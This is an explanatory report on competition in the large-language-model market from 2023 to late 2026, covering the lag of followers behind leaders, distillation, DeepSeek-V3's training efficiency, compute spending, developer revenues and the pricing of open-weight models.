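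Developers had much less protection against switching within a single cloud provider's model catalogue. A Google Vertex customer could compare Gemini with Claude without opening a new account, and switching required only rewriting prompts and retesting. Azure customers' rapid move to GPT-4o shows how quickly firms could replace a model with another on the same cloud. But GPT-4o was an upgrade from the same developer, so the move probably overstates how easily they would have left OpenAI.

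Switching was less of a risk for a cloud company than for the developers whose models it sold. Amazon had no leading model of its own in 2024, but it could keep a customer who replaced one developer's model with another's, as long as its Bedrock service offered both.

A developer that fell behind could therefore expect its cloud partner to delay the loss of some customers, especially large companies with slow approval procedures and long spending commitments. The delay depended on the partner not selling the better model, and Azure began selling Anthropic's models after the period that Demirer and colleagues studied. Customers also stayed with a developer for reasons unrelated to the cloud. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet launched on OpenRouter, where competing models were available through the same API, its users still came mainly from Claude 3.5.

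## How quickly did other developers reach the leaders' capabilities?

Other developers took about a year to match GPT-4, and since then those behind the leader have usually trailed the best available model by several months. Business customers could leave OpenAI only if another developer had a model good enough for their work. In the spring of 2023, some people expected free models to reach that standard within weeks.

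### The "no moat" memo

In early April 2023, Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated a document inside the company arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI could keep its lead over open-source AI. It leaked a month later, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. A moat, in Warren Buffett's sense, is anything that protects a company's profits from competitors. *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory* (Daniel, 2023) named Sernau as the document's author.

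Sernau's main evidence was what outsiders had done in the few weeks since Meta's first Llama model leaked. They had made it run on a laptop, taught it to follow instructions, and built chatbots on it for $100 to $300 each. One of these, Vicuna, had reached "parity" with Google's Bard when GPT-4 judged the answers, though Sernau called that method suspect. In a test of another, Koala, people preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time.

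This work was cheap largely because of a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model stores its parameters in large tables of numbers. Ordinary further training changes every number, whereas LoRA leaves the tables alone and learns a correction to each one, written as the product of two thin tables. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and a correction of rank 8, the sizes are

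full correction: 4,096 × 4,096 ≈ 16.8 million numbers

LoRA correction: 2 × 4,096 × 8 ≈ 66,000 numbers

LoRA therefore trains 1/256 as many numbers. People can also share these corrections and stack them. Sernau expected many small, quick improvements to overtake giant models, because a company that retrains a giant model from scratch discards the earlier improvements. He also thought that Google could not keep secrets while its researchers kept leaving for competitors, and that few customers would pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good.

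Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, found the memo's analysis convincing enough to stand on its own even if it turned out to be fake. Patel and Ahmad disagreed with the analysis, as did the other researchers they asked.

The most useful reply came later that month in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023), from the Berkeley group that had built Koala. The group trained small models on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, exam questions and programming, the models did no better than before the extra training, and adding more conversations didn't help. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its knowledge, and the crowd workers often missed the errors.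 Starting from a larger model helped much more than adding conversations.

Sernau was right that adapting a model had become cheap, but he wrongly expected this to be enough to match the leaders. Most of the developers that passed GPT-4 in 2024 trained large models of their own, which Sernau had called "the hard path".

### How to measure a lag

Epoch AI estimates how many months Chinese developers are behind American ones by comparing their best models on its index of many benchmarks. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last day on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag is the time between the two days, and Epoch AI averages it over all the days.

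Suppose (with invented numbers) that the best American model scores 130 from January, 136 from May and 142 from September. If the best Chinese model scores 136 on 1 December, American models have been above that score since the start of September, so the lag is three months. If it scores 134, they have been above it since the start of May, so the lag is seven months. A difference of two points, which is well within the uncertainty of most scores, more than doubles the lag.

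The measured lag depends as much on the counting rule as on the scores. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts from the first day any closed model reached the follower's score. In the example, that day was 1 May, so the model that scores 136 would be seven months behind by this rule and three months behind by Epoch AI's.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from 4 to 14 months. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which a Chinese developer first passed in May 2024. Epoch AI also estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

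Although nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, the second lag is much shorter, partly because Western companies released weights too. Llama 3.1 405B came within two points of the best closed model in July 2024. The rule for open-weight models is probably also more generous. In its latest update, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. By that rule, the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. It would have averaged six months if open-weight models had been required to score higher.

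Other recent estimates measure the lag in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in October 2026. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to seven months. According to NDTV, the institute's estimate for most of 2025 was six to ten months.

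| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese behind American, general ability (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| Open-weight behind closed, general ability (Epoch AI) | January 2023 – October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open-weight behind closed, general ability (Epoch AI) | January – May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight behind closed, cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
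| Open-weight behind closed, cybersecurity (UK institute) | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Open-weight behind closed, cybersecurity (UK institute) | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |

Epoch AI thinks its general figures probably understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and the leading closed developers sometimes keep their best models to themselves. The trend is also unclear. The UK institute saw the gap narrow in 2026, but Ahmed (2026) reported in late November, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. The safest reading is that the lag shrank a good deal after GPT-4 and has since stayed between a few months and most of a year.

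### Published methods and departing staff

New methods often take far more resources to discover than to copy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI revealed little about how o1 worked, but once rivals knew that such a model was possible, they could tell where to direct their research.

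Developers published less about their models in this period. In 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 contained almost no such information. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) suggests that better methods then spread mainly when employees moved to another company. Former employees of leading developers also founded two competitors, Anthropic and Mistral.

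Leaders can also read what followers publish and hire their staff, which limits how much publication and hiring help followers catch up. Character.AI's founders went back to Google, for example. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Copying also takes time, because a developer that understands a rival's method on the day of its release may still need a training run of several months to use it. Followers still have to do their own research too, and MiniMax and Z.ai spent most of their research and development compute on experiments and other work outside their final training runs.

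### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

Even a developer that learns nothing from its rivals can eventually afford what they once did, because the cost of reaching a given level falls. Pilz and colleagues separate two causes. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years, which is a 1.4-fold improvement a year. Better algorithms then reduced the number of operations needed. In image recognition, the compute required for a fixed accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, or 2.5-fold a year. Together they imply

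1.4 × 2.5 ≈ 3.5-fold lower cost a year

That agrees well with actual prices. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell about 3.8-fold a year.

The evidence for language models was thinner in 2023, but it pointed to a similar rate. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the start-up MosaicML claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after the original GPT-4 and was better, but took about 6.4 times less compute to train. Even if it had only matched GPT-4, algorithms would have improved 2.9-fold a year (6.4^(12/21) ≈ 2.9), although DeepSeek was probably more efficient than most developers.

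### Why Meta gave Llama away

Capabilities spread fastest through released weights, since anyone who downloads a model has its capabilities the same day. Meta was the most important source of released weights in 2023 and 2024. It could afford to give Llama away because its advertising business didn't depend on selling access to models. Korinek and Vipra add that Meta also had a motive, since it was late to LLMs. The first Llama was clearly below the frontier, so few customers would have paid for it, and releasing it openly was the only way for Meta to matter in the market.

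Sernau considered Meta the one clear winner from the leak, because outsiders were improving models built on its design and it could put those improvements straight into its own products. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a similar point in a July 2024 essay and also argued that open models protect users' privacy and are safer because many people can inspect them. These arguments may have been sincere, but they also suited Meta because it was behind. Its licence was not completely open, since it excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which kept rival social networks from benefiting.

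Llama did less to help other developers catch up with GPT-4 than its fame suggests. Llama 2 70B, the best version in 2023, scores 113 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 126 for the launch version of GPT-4. Meta first reached GPT-4's level with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, after Anthropic and Google had already done so with their own models. Llama mainly made that level of capability available to people who could never have trained such a model themselves.

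Chinese companies later took over much of Meta's role. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that, among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese organisations accounted for 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads and American ones for 15.8%. DeepSeek alone accounted for 9.6%. Most of the rest went to individuals and international groups, many of whom repackage other developers' models. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, but they show whose weights people wanted. DeepSeek's success also persuaded other developers to release their weights. Baidu, for instance, cited DeepSeek when it gave up its commitment to closed models.

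### Distillation

Distillation, as most people now loosely use the term, means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Gudibande and colleagues tried this early on, and their experiment mostly failed. Their one success was a model trained only on about 6,000 examples of one kind of factual question, with ChatGPT's answers. It came close to matching ChatGPT, but only on that kind of question.

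Distillation worked much better two years later. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model, and several smaller models that it made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on R1's outputs. Epoch AI compares the models' scores on two mathematics benchmarks (AIME and MATH) and one of difficult science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
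| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B trained on R1 | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 7B trained on R1 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B trained on R1 | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The two results can be reconciled, partly because Qwen2.5 was a far stronger starting point than the first Llama and already had much of the knowledge that the 2023 models lacked. R1's outputs also contain long worked solutions, from which a model can learn problem-solving methods as well as style. Mathematics is also a fairly narrow field. The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but less than half of it on GPQA, which requires more knowledge.

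About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, according to Epoch AI, less than a thousandth of a typical frontier training set. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of tasks, but probably not tenfold. Developing strong reasoning usually also requires large-scale reinforcement learning, for which the follower needs its own chips.

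Most leading developers' terms forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs, but the ban is difficult to enforce. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected up to 100 billion tokens. By September 2026, US government agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites analysts who said this was not the only reason for the companies' progress.

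If distillation is important, the measured lag depends partly on what the leaders do. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese developers' abilities into those they produce with their own chips, talent and data and those they get from the United States, through means such as smuggled chips or distillation. If a leader stopped offering its best model to the public, followers could not distill it and might slow down.

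### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented case of a follower that caught up with little compute. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the company trained it on 2,048 H800s, Nvidia's export version of the H100, and used 2.788 million chip-hours. With all the chips running day and night, that takes

2,788,000 ÷ (2,048 × 24) ≈ 57 days

Meta reported 30.8 million chip-hours for training Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times as many as for DeepSeek-V3, yet V3 scores about five points higher on Epoch AI's index. The last row of the table divides each model's training compute by its chip-hours.

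| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion (of 671 billion) | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | over 15 trillion |
| Training compute (operations) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours | 2.8 million | 30.8 million |
| Operations per chip per second | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ |

DeepSeek used about an eleventh of the chip-hours that Meta used to train Llama. The two companies got almost the same amount of work out of each chip, so nearly all of the saving came from DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design, which uses about an eleventh as many parameters for each token as Llama does (37 billion versus 405 billion).

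Most of V3's layers contain 256 specialised blocks and one shared block, and each token passes through the shared block and only eight of the specialised ones. Meta had considered such a mixture-of-experts design but chose a conventional one because it expected training to be more stable. Another drawback of V3's design is that all 671 billion parameters have to fit in the chips' memory when the model is in use.

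Several other choices helped DeepSeek to get that much work out of weaker chips:

- It did most calculations with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which roughly doubles a chip's peak speed.
- It scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data travelled between them, which made up for the H800's slow connections.
- It compressed what the model stores about earlier text, which mainly makes long conversations cheaper to run.

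DeepSeek-V3's final training run cost $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The comparable figure for GPT-4's final run, also at rental prices, is about $80 million. DeepSeek stated that its figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the purchase price of the chips, which would have been $51–61 million at $25,000 to $30,000 each. If final runs took the same share of research and development compute at DeepSeek as at MiniMax and Z.ai (12–23%), the compute used to develop V3 cost roughly $25–45 million. That is still very little for a frontier developer, but a newcomer could not have developed a comparable model with only $5.6 million.

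It is unclear how much OpenAI's models contributed to V3. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but it did not publish it. V3 sometimes told users that it was ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence of distillation because the web contains many of ChatGPT's answers. In a paper in *Nature* later that year, DeepSeek acknowledged that its web data contained such answers and denied adding them on purpose. DeepSeek also said that it had trained V3 on outputs from one of its own reasoning models. Distillation from OpenAI might have made V3 better, but it can't explain the low number of chip-hours, which follows from the model's design and the amount of training text.

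DeepSeek's R1, built on V3, appeared four months after o1-preview. Epoch AI estimates R1's total training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas people do use the open-weight models of mid-2026 for such work. That is surely an exaggeration, but a follower's model may well match a leader's test scores some time before it is equally useful.

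### Why catching up is not drawing level

A model's performance depends on how much its developer invests in compute and how efficiently training turns that investment into performance. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of training becoming more efficient for everyone. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys better performance. The largest investors also benefit from this, so they usually reach new capabilities first.

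Suppose that a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and that efficiency doubles every year. If the follower's compute stays the same, it reaches the leader's present level when efficiency has improved tenfold:

2^t = 10, so t = log 10 ÷ log 2 ≈ 3.3 years

If its compute also grows 2.4-fold a year, the two improvements multiply:

(2 × 2.4)^t = 10, so t = log 10 ÷ log 4.8 ≈ 1.5 years

But the leader improves as well. The table shows both developers' effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) if the leader's compute also grows 2.4-fold a year. The follower starts at 1.

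| Years from now | Follower | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 48 |
| 1.5 | 10.5 | 105 |
| 3 | 111 | 1,106 |

After a year and a half, the follower has matched the leader's earlier level of compute, but the leader still has ten times as much. The lag stays at about 1.5 years as long as both grow at the same rate. To catch up, the follower has to grow faster. If its compute grew fourfold a year while the leader's grew 2.4-fold, catching up would take about 4.5 years.

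The measured lag gives a rough idea of how much the other channels helped. At these growth rates, a seven-month lag corresponds to a 2.5-fold difference in effective compute (4.8^(7/12) ≈ 2.5). Epoch AI describes many Chinese developers as having about a tenth of the leaders' compute. If both figures are right, something made up for a factor of about four. This was most likely distillation and unusually efficient designs such as V3's, although the best-funded Chinese companies also had more compute than Epoch AI's figure suggests.

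How much a constant lag matters depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues point out that some tasks have a ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Recognising a fixed set of voice commands is one example. Followers can match the leaders on such tasks even if they never catch up in general ability. Other tasks have a threshold, below which a model is of little use. If a new model is the first that can be trusted to finish a long programming job, its developer has that market to itself until followers reach the same threshold, and by then it may have crossed the next one.

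## Which advantages lasted after rivals caught up?

By 2025 many companies could build a model as good as GPT-4, which makes the two years after 2024 a fairly hard test of the advantages developers held in 2024. Compute stayed scarce, and the companies that owned it did very well. But the developer that used the most chips in late 2025 had neither the best model nor the largest revenue by late 2026. Google finally began to gain Gemini users through its existing products. Privately held text made little visible difference.

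### Compute stayed scarce

The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. By then, matching the scale of GPT-4's training run was no longer very difficult. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of training runs of that size at once, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each had more than a million. They still wanted far more, to develop new models and serve users.

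OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic disclosed longer-term commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing that Fortune reported in November 2026. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that stretch past 2031. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's commitments equal about two years of its revenue and Anthropic's about thirteen. Anthropic's revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, which makes its commitments more plausible, but the company has to keep growing quickly to pay for them.

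Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit in the previous one, and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. Even a developer with plenty of customers had to pay heavily for compute it had not ordered well in advance.

Musk's xAI shows how the value of owning chips changed. In 2024 it built its own data centre to catch up with its competitors. It is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX, and is called SpaceXAI. By September 2026 SpaceX was renting some of its computing capacity to two of those competitors, Anthropic and Google, probably because it could earn more by renting out that capacity than by using it for Grok.

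### The third-largest user of compute had the best model

Epoch AI ranks OpenAI and Google DeepMind first and second in compute at the end of 2025, although the estimated ranges overlap too much to be sure of the order. Anthropic was third and Meta probably fourth. The table compares this order with scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Its index gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The first three scores come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

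| Developer | Rank by compute, end of 2025 | Model tested in autumn 2026 | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 |
| Anthropic | 3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| Meta | 4 | Muse Wonder | 44 |

The table leaves out Meta's stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. Even so, 44 is a poor result for a company with nearly a million H100-equivalents in its AI lab. The compute figures are almost a year older than the models, and Anthropic has been buying more compute since.

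Anthropic's lead depends on the measure. Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task on the index, more than any of the other 72 models with a cost figure. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI's best model matched Anthropic's for about 40% of the cost. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first, ahead of Fable 5.2, on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, although it found the model weak at software engineering. So the three developers with the most compute also had the three best models, much as in 2024, but their order within that group had little to do with how much compute each had.

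For a few months in 2026, it seemed that a developer without such compute could succeed. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that six developers had a model above 50 on an earlier version of the index in July, up from two in early June. One of the six was the Chinese start-up Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 came third, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and at about a third of the cost per task. Fable 5 had taken first place only five weeks before K3 came out.

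Moonshot's position looked weaker in October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its index so that 60% of it rests on private tests or hidden answers, which are harder for developers to prepare for. The gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one widened from 3 points to 12, with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on 46. Since the test changed as well as the models, it is more likely that the older tests had made the followers look closer than they were than that the leaders pulled away that month.

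### Data helped most, if anywhere, in video

In text models, the companies with the largest private data collections did not pull ahead. Meta had the biggest social networks, but its models scored well below those of Anthropic, which has no large platform. Google's models did well, but Google also had more compute than almost anyone, so their results are weak evidence that data from YouTube or Search helped.

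Image and video models give better evidence of which advantages lasted. Vercel, which hosts web applications, also runs a router similar to OpenRouter. Its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) ranks Seedance, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, first in video for July 2026, both in videos generated and in money spent. Google's model led in images, with 45% against 42% for OpenAI's.

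ByteDance's success fits the idea that a large video library helps. But Google owns YouTube and did not lead in video, while SpaceXAI, whose social network is mainly short text posts, came second with 31% of the videos. The leads in video and images were also only a month old, since in June SpaceXAI had generated the most videos and OpenAI the most images. Two months of data from one router's customers can't establish a lasting advantage, though they make video the most promising place to look for one.

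Customer data could be another lasting advantage. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* calls the leaders' advantage in pre-training data "largely illusory" and argues that any real data advantage comes from customers' use of a product. Such an advantage should be visible in coding, where Anthropic collected more than 80% of what Vercel's customers spent on coding agents in July. If data from that use had improved Anthropic's models much faster than its rivals' models improved, its lead in coding should have widened. Instead, OpenAI took first place on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents that month, by 80 points to 77, and the two companies tied in September.

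### Google's reach began to count

ChatGPT kept its lead among consumers, but the lead shrank. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reports that OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It reached that number in August 2026. The table combines the companies' own counts with May 2026 estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, which applies one method to every app. Most of the figures come from The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

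| Assistant | Company's latest count | Sensor Tower, monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion a week (September 2026) | 1.1 billion |
| Gemini | over 1 billion a month (October 2026) | 662 million |
| Meta AI | 1 billion a month (May 2025) | – |
| Claude | – | 245 million |
| Grok | 117 million a month (March 2026) | – |

Google's own count of Gemini users for May was 900 million, a third more than Sensor Tower's. Gemini's growth is clearer than its exact number of users. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the app had 650 million monthly users in the autumn of 2025 and gained over 50% in a year. It also cites estimates by the research firm Comscore that ChatGPT's share of the prompts Americans sent to seven assistants fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore did not publish the size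 of its panels, but *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) describes the same shift.

Google already had Android and Google Search in 2024, when Gemini had a small share, so they don't seem to explain its later growth on their own. Gemini's models and app have improved a great deal since then, and Google's reach may have started to matter once people who tried Gemini found it as good as ChatGPT. That would match the search experiment by Allcott and colleagues, in which people stayed with Bing largely because it was better than they had expected.

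Wide distribution helped companies less if their assistants were weaker. Meta AI reached a billion monthly users in 20 months, faster than any rival, but Meta has not published a total since May 2025. Microsoft reported in January 2026 that it had sold 15 million subscriptions to Copilot in Office, equal to about 3% of its roughly 450 million paying business users of Office.

Claude grew without any of these channels. The analytics firm Similarweb estimates that Claude's mobile app went from 9 million monthly users in August 2025 to 157 million a year later. In Comscore's estimates, Gemini gained 13 of the 20 points that ChatGPT lost. The other seven went to assistants with less reach than Google's and to Meta's, which has more.

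ChatGPT's popularity did not secure its place on the iPhone. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple would base its next generation of models, including those behind a new version of Siri, on Gemini. Apple had no leading model of its own, but its distribution let it choose among suppliers.

### Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI took in about $10 billion, The Next Web reported. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through partners such as Amazon's cloud in full, while OpenAI usually doesn't. Axios reported in October that counting them in full had raised one estimate of OpenAI's annualised revenue from about $50 billion to $70 billion. If the same correction applies to the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue on Anthropic's basis would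 be

$10 billion × (70 ÷ 50) = $14 billion

which still leaves Anthropic ahead. A developer with fewer consumers than OpenAI or Google, and no advertising business, had become the largest of the independent developers by selling mainly to businesses.

Lock-in doesn't explain much of this. On Vercel's router, changing models takes one line of code, and in July three-quarters of the larger teams shifted at least a tenth of their use between models. Anthropic still collected 65% of spending that month with 30% of the tokens, at an average price 4.4 times that of all other providers combined. Its share of spending has exceeded 60% in every month Vercel has measured, though Vercel values requests at list prices, so private discounts don't show. These customers could switch easily but mostly kept paying, presumably because cheaper models were worse at their hardest work.

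The table compares the two developers' profitability with that of Google's cloud business. The Google figures come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

| Third quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | +$11.1 billion |
| Anthropic | $17 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | −$10.9 billion (adjusted) |

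Google Cloud sells much more than AI, and its operating profit excludes $7.7 billion of AI research that Alphabet reports separately. Subtracting all of that would still leave a profit of $3.4 billion. Google Cloud's operating profit had also tripled in a year, so renting out scarce computing capacity was, for the time being, a better business than using it to develop models. Cloud companies gained as shareholders too. By February 2026, Amazon valued its $8 billion investment in Anthropic at $60.6 billion, although that valuation relies on Amazon's own assumptions.

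### A third of the use and 4% of the revenue

If models had become interchangeable, free ones should have taken most of the money out of the market. Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, announced in 2026 that open models handle roughly a third of real-world AI use but capture only 4% of the revenue. Many people have quoted the two numbers together, including Mozilla's own chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*

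The two numbers seem to come from different samples. Business Standard (2026) traces the one-third figure to tokens on OpenRouter in late 2025. The 4% figure matches the earlier figures from Nagle and Yue, who put the open-weight share of tokens at about 20%. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, which also cites Mozilla's report, pairs the 4% with the 20%.

The mismatch matters because the two shares together imply a price:

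relative price = (open share of revenue ÷ open share of tokens) ÷ (closed share of revenue ÷ closed share of tokens)

If open-weight models account for 4% of revenue and 20% of tokens, their average price per token is (4 ÷ 20) ÷ (96 ÷ 80) ≈ 0.17, or about a sixth, of the price for closed models. This matches the average that Nagle and Yue report. If open-weight models instead account for a third of tokens, as in the headline version, their price would be only about a twelfth of the closed price. The headline version therefore makes open-weight models look half as expensive, and half as able to earn money, as they were.

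Vercel measures both shares in one sample, so its figures are more reliable, but they cover only one router and count only four Chinese developers as open-weight.

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Share of spending | Implied relative price |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | under 4% | under a tenth |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | about a sixth |

The June figures, from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), are similar to Mozilla's. In July, DeepSeek overtook Google to become the second-largest developer by tokens, but its share of spending barely changed. Nearly all the new spending went to Moonshot and another Chinese developer, Z.ai, whose latest models cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. Customers were evidently willing to pay for an open-weight model if it could do harder work. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in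 Enterprise AI*, which cites the June figures, suggests that open-weight models may gain a large share of use well before they earn much revenue.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes a similar split, with closed models used for valuable tasks and open-weight models for large volumes of cheaper work. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) quotes a developer's estimate that an hour of assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and under 50 cents with DeepSeek. Many businesses that like open-weight models still don't rely on them. In Mozilla's survey of more than 950 developers, 79% used open models but only 51% had put one into a finished product, compared with 63% for closed models.

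Krikorian expects the software around the model, often called a harness, to become the next advantage. A harness controls what an AI agent can see, remember and do, and Mozilla reports that changing it can affect performance more than changing the model. A company whose agent's memory sits inside one developer's harness would lose that memory if it switched developers. The argument is plausible, though Mozilla has an obvious interest in it. Vercel's customers switched models easily in 2026, so this kind of lock-in is more a risk than an established fact.

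### Withheld models and AI-assisted research

Leaders have two newer ways to stay ahead, which work best together. The first is to withhold their strongest models. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos 5 to the public, so outsiders could not test it, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. In October 2026, Google initially limited Gemini 4 Carbon to a group of trusted cyber defenders. The companies may have restricted access mainly for safety or security, but doing so also keeps rivals from distilling the models.

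Developers behind the leaders also withhold models. Moonshot had not yet published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro when Artificial Analysis ranked it the best open-weight model, and Meta now keeps its leading models closed. Both decisions delay people even further behind who depend on free weights.

The other way is to use a strong internal model to develop the next one. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026). A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in its recent gains. The companies may be measuring different things,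 and none of these statements shows how much sooner a particular model arrived.

Even a substantial effect would be hard to see from outside. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a follower's compute grows 2.4-fold a year and its efficiency doubles, for a total of 4.8-fold. If AI tools let the leader triple its efficiency each year instead of doubling it, the gap in effective compute would widen by a factor of 1.5 annually. The time that the follower needs to reach the leader's current level would then grow by

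log 1.5 ÷ log 4.8 ≈ 0.26 years, or about three months, every year

Three months is within the uncertainty of most estimates of the lag. A leader could also hide part of the lag by not releasing its best model.

None of the leading companies shows signs yet of pulling away from the others. Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis's index by four points in June 2026 and by one in July. OpenAI drew level in September and was three points behind again in November. But these companies all use strong models in their own research, so their gains may cancel out. A widening gap would more likely appear between them and developers such as Moonshot. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* found no visible tendency for closed models to pull away as of October, but Artificial Analysis's private tests suggest that the gap was larger than many people had thought.

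### How the predictions did

The theories that economists applied to LLMs in 2023 and 2024 have a mixed record so far.

| Prediction | Record up to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Spending escalates with the market (Sutton) | Right so far. OpenAI's quarterly revenue almost tripled in a year, and so did its compute budget |
| Near-identical models sell at running cost (Bertrand) | Partly right. Prices collapsed for cheap models, but customers paid a large premium for the best ones |
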